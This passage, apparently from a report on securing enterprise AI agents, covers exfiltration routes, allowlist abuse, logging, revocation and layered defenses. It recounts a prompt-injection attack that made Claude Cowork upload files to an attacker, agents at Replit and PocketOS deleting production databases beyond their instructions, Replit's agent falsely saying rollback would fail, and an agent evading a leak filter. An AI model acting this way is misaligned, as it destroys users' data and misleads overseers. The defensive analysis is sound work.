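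According to PromptArmor, chat apps such as Slack and Telegram automatically fetch links to show previews, so an attacker can receive the data as soon as the assistant posts its answer. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, shares a remedy from the researcher Johann Rehberger, which is for a program that posts to Slack to turn off previews for its messages.

Banning all outside images would make some answers less useful. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a compromise. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise it tries another site or warns the user. An address that existed beforehand is unlikely to contain Alice's prices. But the choice of page can still reveal information,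 as it did when Dana's program opened a supplier's site only if a worker was on sick leave. OpenAI also says the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

Name lookups are an easily overlooked way for data to leak. Before a program connects to a site by name, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's numerical address. That query can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so the name can carry data out even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. An AWS sandbox for AI-written code blocked the web but allowed lookups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that AWS at first called this intended behavior. AWS closed the gap on 15 April 2026, according to BeyondTrust (2026).

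Ghosh's sandbox has no network card, so code inside it can't make DNS lookups. The host looks up an unlisted name only after a person has approved it. NVIDIA suggests a milder measure, restricting lookups to trusted servers. This helps only if those servers refuse suspicious names, since they would otherwise forward the queries.

### When an allowed domain is too broad

Most proxies use a list of permitted domains. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends domain names over IP addresses because outside services change their IP addresses. These lists can be long; *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents behind a list of 205 domains, adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web.

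Anyone can open an account on many permitted domains, including an attacker. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports an attack on Claude Cowork that PromptArmor demonstrated in January 2026. Cowork's proxy had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own service because the product can't run without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was permitted, much as EchoLeak's data had left through an approved Microsoft service.

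Anthropic now regards each entry on the list as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain permits everything that anyone can do there. To fix the flaw, it added a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests. Because the proxy runs there, code that took over the virtual machine might be able to interfere with it.

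Companies can restrict traffic to their own accounts at other providers too. Microsoft explains that blocking its shared sign-in address would shut employees out of Outlook on the web, so it offers tenant restrictions, which let a company allow only accounts from organizations it approves. Anthropic has a similar feature for its Enterprise and Console customers. The customer's proxy adds the identifiers of its permitted organizations to each request, and Anthropic refuses accounts and API keys from any other organization.

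Where a provider offers nothing like this, the proxy can allow only certain operations, such as reading from the carrier's shipment page. *Sandlock* supports such rules. They limit data leaks but don't prevent them all, because a read request can carry data in its URL. The proxy must also verify the destination. Anthropic's open-source sandbox normally trusts the host name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so code could disguise a connection to another host.

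Account binding only stops data from going to someone else's account. It wouldn't stop the assistant from putting the price list in a folder of the company's own account that outsiders can open, because every request would carry the right identity. The company has to prevent that in the folder's sharing settings.

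## Operations: inventory, logs, revocation and recovery

A company can set all these controls correctly at launch and still lose them over the next two years as developers add tools to the assistant, someone shares a folder more widely, and the person who understood the connectors leaves. The company needs to keep track of its agents, record what they do, and be able to cut off their access quickly and repair the damage when something goes wrong.

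### Registering and retiring an agent

According to Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a company has to know where its agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. The register entry for Alice's assistant could name the head of customer accounts as the assistant's owner. It could give the assistant's purpose as reading supplier mail, finding contract terms and updating delivery dates, and list every grant with its reason and next review date. If a developer later adds access to the payroll file, the reviewer can see that the stated purpose does not require it.

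Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* divides responsibility for an agent between two roles. Owners are technical administrators who manage the agent's configuration, and sponsors are business owners who answer for its purpose, lifecycle and access reviews. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, quotes Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches, on a similar division. Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved an agent should own the outcome, and the head of security should control what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it.

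Permissions should expire unless someone renews them. Microsoft lets a company give an agent a package of permissions with an end date. Microsoft says the agent's sponsor receives a notice as the date approaches and can request an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. Forgotten permissions therefore expire, but an agent may also stop working because its sponsor is on holiday. When a sponsor leaves the company, the system passes the role to someone else, but Microsoft warns that the new sponsor is told only if the company has set up notifications.

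Retiring the assistant takes more than switching off its server, because tokens that other companies issued keep working, as they did after Context.ai's shutdown. Alice's company could proceed in this order:

1. Disable the assistant's identity at the authorization server, so that it gets no new tokens.
2. Revoke its refresh tokens at every outside vendor, and cancel its keys with the services that issued them.
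3. Cancel its scheduled jobs and remove it from the settings of any agent that hands it work.
4. Delete its memory and index, but keep its logs for as long as the retention schedule says.
5. Try the old credentials and confirm that every service refuses them.

### Tools and grants that nobody listed

The register goes out of date as soon as an employee connects a tool without telling anyone, as the Vercel employee did. In an Illumio survey, 26% of respondents said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

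Other grants are appropriate when made but remain active after they are no longer needed. A pilot project ends but its service account stays, or a developer creates a key for a short test and leaves it in a file. Kolhe (2026), in *Identity and Authorization*, says the tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift had stayed active for months after the work that needed them had ended. Teams also grant broad access at first and plan to narrow it once they understand the agent, but Nandakumara says they rarely do.

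To find such grants, the company can compare the register with records kept elsewhere. Its identity provider lists service accounts and the outside applications that employees have approved. The outbound proxy shows which machines contact model providers and MCP servers. A scanner can look for keys in source code and settings files, and expense claims may reveal unreported subscriptions. None of these sources will show an employee pasting company data into a personal account on a private phone.

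If a grant has no entry in the register and nobody has used it for 90 days, the company should disable it and wait before deleting it. The grant may belong to a program that runs for only one month a year, such as one that prepares the annual accounts.

### A log entry for one tool call

When the assistant changes the date in the customer's record, the connector could write this entry:

```json
{
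  "time": "2026-02-24T10:02:07Z",
  "request": "req-88213",
  "user": "alice",
  "agent": "assistant-7, release 41",
  "delegation": ["alice", "assistant-7"],
  "tool": "update_record",
  "arguments": {
    "record": "customer-3120",
    "field": "delivery_date",
    "value": "2026-03-14"
  },
  "sources": ["mail-5561, outside", "contract-207, page 4"],
  "decision": "allowed by rule 12",
  "result": "changed from 2026-03-01"
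}
```

The request number links this entry to the searches that came before it. If the contract reader had made the call, the delegation field would contain three names. Each of the main fields answers a question that an investigator could otherwise only guess at:

| Field | What an investigator cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| User | Whose permissions the call used, and whom to ask about it |
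| Agent | Whether a person or a program made the change, and which release of the program |
| Delegation chain | Which agents handled the request, and so where an attacker might have altered it |
| Tool | What kind of action the agent attempted |
| Arguments | Which record and value to correct |
| Data sources | Which mail may have caused the call, and who else received the same mail |
| Decision | Whether a rule allowed the call, a person approved it or no check ran |
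| Result | Whether the change took effect, and what the old value was |

Many companies seem to lack even an inventory and logs. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations in a March 2026 survey could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Aembit, which sells access management for software, commissioned the survey.

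The sources field can list the texts that were in the prompt but can't show which one led to the call. Investigators would still have two documents to read instead of the whole mailbox.

In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued guidance on agents jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. TechInformed reports that the agencies tell operators to record prompts, tool calls, memory use, decisions, privilege changes and the agent's internal reasoning. The reasoning may offer clues, but the model generates it, so an attacker who steers the model can influence it. Connectors and other enforcement points should produce the most important log entries, and they should also log the calls they refuse.

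### Showing that nobody changed the log

An intruder who can edit the log can hide the theft. To make edits detectable, the logging program can compute a fingerprint for each entry that also depends on the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two pieces. If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the logging machine could recompute all these fingerprints, so the program should send its latest one to a separate system every minute. The intruder could then rewrite at most the last minute of entries without causing a mismatch.

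The chain reveals a change, but restoring the original text requires a second copy. The chain also doesn't detect an entry that was already false when an intruder wrote it, or a call that no component logged.

Chaining log entries can also make deletion harder. If Jonas's name is in entry 500 and the company erases it, the chain breaks just as it would after tampering. The company can avoid this by keeping the conversation text in a separate store and putting only a fingerprint, computed from the text and a random number, in the chained entry. It can then delete the text and the random number when the retention period ends, and the chain still verifies.

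### How long a stolen token works

Suppose a thief copies the assistant's refresh token for the customer database. With it, the thief can keep getting new access tokens, each valid for 60 minutes. The database checks access tokens offline, which means it verifies the signature and the expiry time without contacting the authorization server. The thief's access lasts for

exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time to propagate + remaining life of the last token

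| Stage | Time taken | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The company detects the theft | 6 hours | 6 h |
| Somebody decides to revoke the token | 1 hour | 7 h |
| The revocation reaches the authorization server | 5 minutes | 7 h 5 min |
| The last access token expires | Up to 60 minutes | 8 h 5 min |

The last hour is included because the thief may have obtained a new access token just before the authorization server stopped issuing them. The database could instead check the token with the authorization server on every request, which would close the window after 7 hours and 5 minutes, about 12% sooner. This would also slow each request a little, and the database would have to reject every request whenever the authorization server was down.

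Detecting the theft in one hour instead of six would save five hours. The company can also easily shorten the decision to disable an agent by letting whoever is on duty make it without calling a meeting. If that takes five minutes instead of an hour, it saves 55 minutes, almost as much as the online check.

Real delays may be longer. In a survey by Trellix, which sells threat-detection software, 600 security chiefs estimated that an insider incident takes an average of about seven hours to detect and another eight to respond to (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). These estimates cover all kinds of insider incidents, including those caused by careless employees, but on those figures the last hour would be about a sixteenth of the total.

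Short-lived tokens are much more useful against a thief who gets only an access token, perhaps from a log file. That token stops working within 60 minutes even if the company never notices the theft.

Revocation also has to cover any tokens that the assistant has passed on. If the contract reader has a token derived from the assistant's, cutting off only the assistant leaves the contract reader with access. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker in which revoking a token also invalidates any tokens derived from it.

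### Unusual behavior and false alarms

Detection takes most of the time, but it is hard to automate because an agent's normal work varies a great deal. A monitoring program can track how often the assistant reads contracts, whom it writes to and how many records it opens in an hour, and raise an alert when the pattern changes. But Alice may ask for one date in the morning and a comparison of 300 orders in the afternoon, and the second request looks much like a theft.

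Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the company's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day and five of them are malicious. A detector catches four of the five and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless calls, the same rate at which Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked ordinary calls in Anthropic's test. The security team gets 204 alerts a day, of which 200 are false. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 17 hours. Security teams already receive an average of more than 2,000 alerts a day, according to a 2025 report cited in Security MEA's *Illumio Launches AI Agent for Faster Threat Detection and Containment*.

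The company can get fewer and better alerts by watching for events that legitimate work almost never causes. It could plant a decoy price list that no task needs, or a fake key that no program uses, and treat any attempt to open the list or use the key as serious. It could also count suspicious events per conversation instead of per call, so that one odd search doesn't raise an alert but an odd search followed by a refused message does.

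The software's response to an alert should depend on how likely the alert is to be correct. If the alarm is false, pausing one conversation until someone reviews it delays Alice by a few minutes. Revoking every token the assistant holds could stop work across the company, and an attacker who learned what triggers the revocation could set it off deliberately by email. An attacker can also stay below every alert threshold by copying only ten records a day.

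Privacy, legal and compliance restrictions also limit monitoring. In the Trellix survey, 46% of respondents named them as a barrier to detection, more than named any other barrier.

### Replit: a freeze that the agent could ignore

Fast revocation doesn't help against damage that takes seconds. In joint guidance, CISA and its partners accept that agents may behave unexpectedly and tell organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" (quoted by TinyFish) ahead of efficiency gains.

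In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to change nothing without approval. With no attacker involved, the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The freeze failed because it existed only as an instruction to the model. The agent still had a working connection to the live database and permission to delete from it. Removing that permission during the freeze would have blocked deletions regardless of what the model produced.

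The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. The agent also said that it had panicked, which many reports repeated. A model's explanation of its own action is only more generated text and can be wrong, as the claim about the rollback was. An investigator should rely on the log and the backups instead.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from the production databases that real users depend on, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The Stack reports that Masad also promised staging environments, where developers can try a change before it goes live.

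Replit's current documentation describes a stricter design:

- The agent can edit the development database but not the production one.
- For most applications, it can read production data through a replica, a read-only copy.
- When the user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.
- The user can first test the new version on a temporary copy of production.
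- If someone removes a whole production database, Replit's support staff can recover it for seven days.

This design stops the agent from repeating the deletion directly, but the agent can still cause one indirectly, because its changes to the structure of the development database reach production when the app is published. If the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit deletes the column's data, so the last safeguard is again a person reading a prompt. The replica also prevents only changes, so an agent misled by hidden text could still read customers' records.

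### PocketOS: nine seconds and one old token

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

An AI agent deleted a database hosted on Railway, a cloud hosting service. According to Railway, as reported by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found a Railway token stored on the user's machine. The token wouldn't expire soon and gave access to the user's entire account. The agent used it to send one command that deleted the storage volume containing the database.

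Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway also gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. This difference was publicly known. On 13 April another customer lost a volume that way, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee explained that the 48 hours applied only to the website.

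The command also made the backups disappear from view. PocketOS founder Crane reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that both the database and its backups had been deleted. Railway, which keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, later recovered all the data. It has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

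Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". That is true only if the agent has no other access to Railway. An agent that can run commands on a laptop can bypass the MCP server with any token it finds there, as this one did. To prevent this, the company would have to remove the old tokens or run the agent in a sandbox where it cannot read them.

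Somebody also has to notice the problem before the undo period ends. If an agent deletes an archive at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour period ends on Sunday afternoon, before Alice is back at work.

### Undoing part of the damage

Restoring a whole database can erase valid changes along with faulty ones. Suppose a faulty release of Alice's assistant writes wrong dates in 400 customer records on Tuesday. Restoring Monday night's backup would correct them but also erase everyone else's changes from Tuesday. Because each log entry contains the old value, a program can instead reverse just those 400 changes. If a colleague has since edited one of the dates by hand, the program should leave that record for a person to check.

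The company also has to restore the assistant itself. A release includes the model version, standing instructions, tool descriptions and permissions, and changing any of them can change the assistant's behavior. If a faulty release saved notes in long-term memory, going back to an earlier release without removing those notes may not fix the problem.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many records a faulty version can reach. The new version could first work on a copy of the customer database, with credentials that don't work on the real one. It could then propose changes to real records for Alice to approve. After that, it could serve 5% of the staff, and finally everyone.

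Each stage of a release has to last long enough to reveal faults. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, a trial of 300 requests has only a 26% chance of showing it (1 − 0.999^300). It takes about 3,000 requests to reach 95%. A trial like this is also a poor test for prompt injection, because an attacker chooses requests deliberately and may wait for the full release.

Tests often miss faults that affect customers. In a survey reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), 61% of respondents whose organizations test before release said an AI feature had passed testing and then failed in front of customers at least once in the past year.

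### What companies said in October 2026

Three surveys published that month, two of them by vendors with a product to sell, asked companies how well they could audit or stop their agents, or how often the agents acted without human approval.

| Who ran it, and what it sells | Whom it asked | Audit or control | Human sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio: software that contains breaches | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets | 84% claimed visibility into AI access; 49% could audit every agent action | 70% let AI act where a person had to approve a year earlier |
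| Salt Security: protection for the interfaces that programs and agents use | Organizations that use agents | 12.5% fully tracked agents' actions; 17.5% could stop agents automatically | Not reported |
| VentureBeat: technology news and research | 140 of its readers and panel members, who chose to take part | Not reported | 56% of those with autonomous agents allowed some unreviewed production changes or planned to within a year |

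The Illumio figures come from Zorz and Lagonsin, and the VentureBeat figures from Plumb. The Salt Security figures come from Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026).

Illumio's two audit figures suggest that general confidence is a poor guide to audit ability, since a third of all respondents claimed visibility but couldn't audit every action. Salt Security's figure for what sounds like the same audit ability is a quarter of Illumio's. Differences in samples and wording probably account for much of that gap, so neither number is a reliable estimate for companies in general. Salt Security also found that 49.8% of organizations reported or suspected unauthorized actions by agents. In the headline of *Survey* (2026), Campus Technology changed this to half of companies that "confirm" such actions.

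The surveys seem to disagree about sign-off too. Illumio describes companies handing over more decisions, while VentureBeat's figure fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Both could be right, because Illumio asked about any decision and VentureBeat only about changes to live systems. VentureBeat also surveyed a different group each month, and the August group had more people with the final say over AI purchases. Among those people, the share still fell from 88% to 61%.

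## How the controls depend on one another

Most of the assistant's controls rely on information from another control. If the identity behind a request is false, as in BodySnatcher, the permission check still passes and leaves a normal log entry.

| Control | What it relies on | What happens, with no error message, if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | The correct identity of the user and the agent | An impostor gets everything the real user may have |
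| Retrieval filter | Current access lists | The search keeps returning a contract to someone who has lost access |
| DLP rule | A label on the file, and software that obeys it | The file enters the prompt like any other |
| Information-flow check | Source labels that survive every handover | A stranger's text counts as the user's own |
| Approval prompt | A description built from the action itself | Alice approves one action and the application performs another |
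| Credential broker | No other copy of the key within the agent's reach | The agent uses the copy and bypasses the broker |
| Outbound proxy | All traffic passing through it, and a narrow list of destinations | Data leaves by another route or through a permitted service |
| Revocation | A complete inventory of agents and tokens | A forgotten token keeps working |
| Investigation | Complete logs | A lost entry looks like an action that never happened |

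One weakness can also hide another. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and four other agencies, gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges and approves payments. The attacker's actions look legitimate in the logs because they are recorded under the agent's trusted identity.

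Logs can fail without any attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a log that recorded every step when programs wrote to it one at a time. It silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses but made writing about 4.5 times slower.

To find such failures, a company has to test the outcome, for example by removing a test user's access to a document and timing how long the search keeps returning it. Confirming that each control is switched on won't reveal them. Jing's tests found four defects in the system, none of which had turned up in design review.

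### Whether layers multiply protection

Security advice usually recommends several layers of defense, so that one can stop what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that nobody who recommends layers says how much protection each one adds.

The usual argument for layering controls is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose three layers each miss 5% of attacks independently, so a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. All three then miss 0.05³ = 0.0125% of attacks, or one in 8,000. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time and gets a joint failure rate of one in ten billion.

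Now suppose that one administrator account can switch off all three layers, and that an attacker controls this account in 1% of cases. The joint failure rate becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 1.01%

which is about 80 times higher. Adding a fourth 5% layer under the same account would lower it only to 1.001%. Protecting the account better, so that an attacker controls it in 0.1% of cases, would lower it to about 0.11%.

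At Alice's company, several layers could share:

- the administrators, who may be able to edit the mail gateway's rules, the proxy's list of destinations and the log settings
- the authorization server's signing key, because every service accepts tokens signed with it
- the orchestrator, which may label incoming text, write approval prompts and record tool calls
- the cloud account that holds both the database and its backups
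- the model, if the same one does the work and checks it

The company can give control of the gateway and the logs to different people. It can also keep backups in an account that no agent's token can access, to avoid what happened at PocketOS.

The multiplication also applies only to layers that could block the same attack. If Norland's hidden line changes a delivery date, nothing leaves the company, so the mail gateway and the proxy add no protection. Similarly, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that access control on retrieval doesn't protect a secret that developers put in the standing instructions.

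### How independent the checkers are

Layers can fail together even if they share no account or server. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. A recent repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial shared failure.

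*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for checks on agents' actions. The test had 1,119 actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed separately | Expected to miss together if independent | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
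| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to about 2.1 layers. Using judges from different vendors made little difference.

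A layer's score on its own was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when Yang counted referrals to a human as misses. But those extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Rules can also be independent but weak, and the rules missed 52.9% of one set of cases that they weren't written for.

Some attacks may be harder to stop by any method. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined jailbreak defenses built around the same model and attributed 71% of their shared failures to how hard each harmful behavior was to elicit from the undefended model. Replacing a shared component would not remove that 71%.

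Yang's attacks did not adapt to the defenses, and the data were too limited to prove that the rules and judges fail independently. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether agents' protection layers are independent enough to provide real assurance. But Yang's results give Alice's company a reason to add an ordinary rule before adding a second AI judge. The joint guidance recommends a secondary agent to check new tasks against policy, but that agent may add little if the company already uses a similar model as a judge.

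### Studies of combined defenses

Few studies test agents' defenses in combination or remove them one at a time. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defenses on AgentDojo tasks, alone and in combinations of up to four. Jing added controls one by one to an agent that runs commands on a computer. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) combined a guard that checks proposed tool calls with a sandbox that blocks network access. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, of the data company Redpanda, tested filters between an agent and simulated business services in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026).

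| Study | Controls | Harmful outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| | Marked text boundaries and a limit on tools | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| | Four defenses | 0% | 5.0% |
| Jing | Policy gate and file check | 30.8% | 100% |
| | The same with a sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |
| Singh and Srinivasa | None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| | Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| | Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 |
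| | Both, with approved requests sent from outside the sandbox | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Millstone and colleagues | Limits on records | 53.3% | 75.1% |
| | Limits on records, fields, text and changes | 0% | 66.2% |

In Chen and colleagues' study, the combination of four defenses mostly stopped the agent from working. Of the agent's 38 failures on harmless tasks, 30 arose from interactions between the defenses. For example, Spotlighting could add its marker to a file's ID number, and the file tool then couldn't find the file. Keeping a record of where cleaned text came from raised task completion from 5% to 35%, still with no successful attacks.

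When the researchers designed attacks for each complete combination, 8% succeeded against both the four defenses and the best pair. The extra defenses had therefore removed almost all of the agent's usefulness without giving better protection against tailored attacks. The pair did improve on single defenses, however. Under the fixed attacks, the agent completed 75.0% of its tasks with both defenses, compared with 48.3% and 52.9% with each one alone.

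Singh and Srinivasa's results show how one control can undo another. The sandbox blocked every theft but also blocked legitimate status reports. To restore the reports, a program outside the sandbox sent any request whose destination the guard had approved. That program also sent secrets to the approved destination, because the guard didn't check the contents of requests. A check for complete lines from the secret file stopped these leaks in the first test, but in a larger test the agent got past it by sending only the secret value.

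They then allowed only a fixed public message. The first version rejected legitimate reports because their line breaks differed. A more tolerant version delivered both legitimate reports and blocked both attacks. The study used one small set of tasks and one local model, so its counts illustrate the mechanism but aren't an estimate of how often it occurs.

Jing's study shows why removing one control at a time is useful. The file check left the 30.8% figure unchanged, but it was meant to stop a different attack, in which someone alters a file after approval. It raised the share of approval attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Jing attributes the sandbox's refusals of harmless tasks to a mismatch with the policy gate, which allowed writing in a temporary folder when the sandbox did not. The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Tests on the real sandbox gave a similar overall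 rate, but results for individual cases often differed.

Some of the lost tasks in Millstone and colleagues' study were meant to be stopped, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy should refuse or hold for approval. In four of 1,065 runs with full protection, the agent also worked out an email address that the filters had hidden, using the person's name and the company's usual address format.

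Other work shows why such evidence is scarce. *PACE* (2026) planned comparisons of its layers, but on two of its benchmarks no attack succeeded even with every layer turned off, so those tests couldn't measure any benefit from the layers. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) left its full layer-by-layer test for future work.

### Who controls what

The controls in the dependency table usually belong to several companies, though one company may have more than one role, as Microsoft does with Copilot.

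| Party | What it controls | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and the provider's copy of prompts | An application that limits what the model's output can do |
| Application builder | The orchestrator, default settings and built-in enforcement points | Correct labels and access lists, and honest tool descriptions |
| Connector vendor | The tool server, its descriptions and its stored tokens | Requests that correctly identify the user and the agent |
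| Customer | Accounts, permissions, labels and approved connections | Software that obeys those settings, and prompt notice of breaches |

Gaps appear where one party makes a decision and another has to carry it out, as with the Copilot fault and the Google tokens that still worked after Context.ai's servers were gone.

Millstone and colleagues found a similar gap by accident. Their policy software added a restriction to a query, but a fault in the simulated service broadened the search filter in 65 runs. A log of only the outgoing request would have shown the correct restriction. The service has to reject any query it can't apply exactly, and somebody has to test that it does.

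Alice's company could go through the dependency table with each supplier and write down who keeps each item correct, who tests it and how soon they report a failure. For stored tokens, the contract should also specify who revokes them after a breach and by when.

The joint guidance only partly settles this division. Its design advice is mainly for developers, but its advice on deployment and operation is for both vendors and operators. It tells organizations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, so customers still have to negotiate the details.

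### What official documents require

Official and industry documents differ more in their legal force than in their general aims:

| Document | Scope | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from six agencies | Organizations that build, sell or use agents | Advice | Published 1 May 2026 |
| NIST control overlays | Several kinds of AI system, including single and multiple agents | Guidelines | Agent overlays not yet published |
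| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 | Risks in agent applications | Voluntary industry list | Published |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Binding law, with fines | Adopted in 2024, with later application dates |

The joint guidance has the most detailed requirements. It calls for each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and for systems to refuse any agent that isn't in a trusted registry. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The guidance also recommends analyzing how components interact, because checking each one separately can miss failures that arise between them.

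NIST's overlays should eventually make such advice easier to audit. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, the agency's catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, renamed in October 2026, includes a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. The agent overlays remain proposed use cases, and NIST's agent identity project is also unfinished.

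The joint guidance refers readers to a list of risks for builders to consider when planning their defenses, published by OWASP, a nonprofit that gives software security advice. The list can help a team notice risks it has overlooked, but a team can tick off every entry and still have all its controls depend on one administrator.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. The measures must suit the circumstances and, where appropriate, address attacks such as data poisoning. The duty falls mainly on the provider that puts the system on the market, while organizations that use it must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. An assistant that screens job applicants for Dana would normally count as high-risk, but one that updates delivery dates probably would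 not.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the law now in force before relying on either set of dates.

### Whether caution costs too much

The joint guidance says organizations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out much of what Alice's assistant does, since it reads contracts and mail. Her company could reasonably object that it would lose hours of useful work every week to avoid attacks that may never happen.

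The agencies reply that autonomy increases the effect of every design flaw and wrong setting, and that security standards and tests for agents are still immature. They also think some repetitive work needs no agent because an organization could simplify or abolish the process. They recommend starting with limited access and expanding it as continued testing supports the change. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organizations will benefit most from careful deployment, good governance and strong security controls.

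The guidance doesn't estimate how much work organizations would forgo, so it can't show that its limit strikes the right balance for every company. Its advice to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility is more useful to Alice's company than a ban on all sensitive tasks. Under that classification, the assistant could change a delivery date on its own but would need approval to send anyone a contract.
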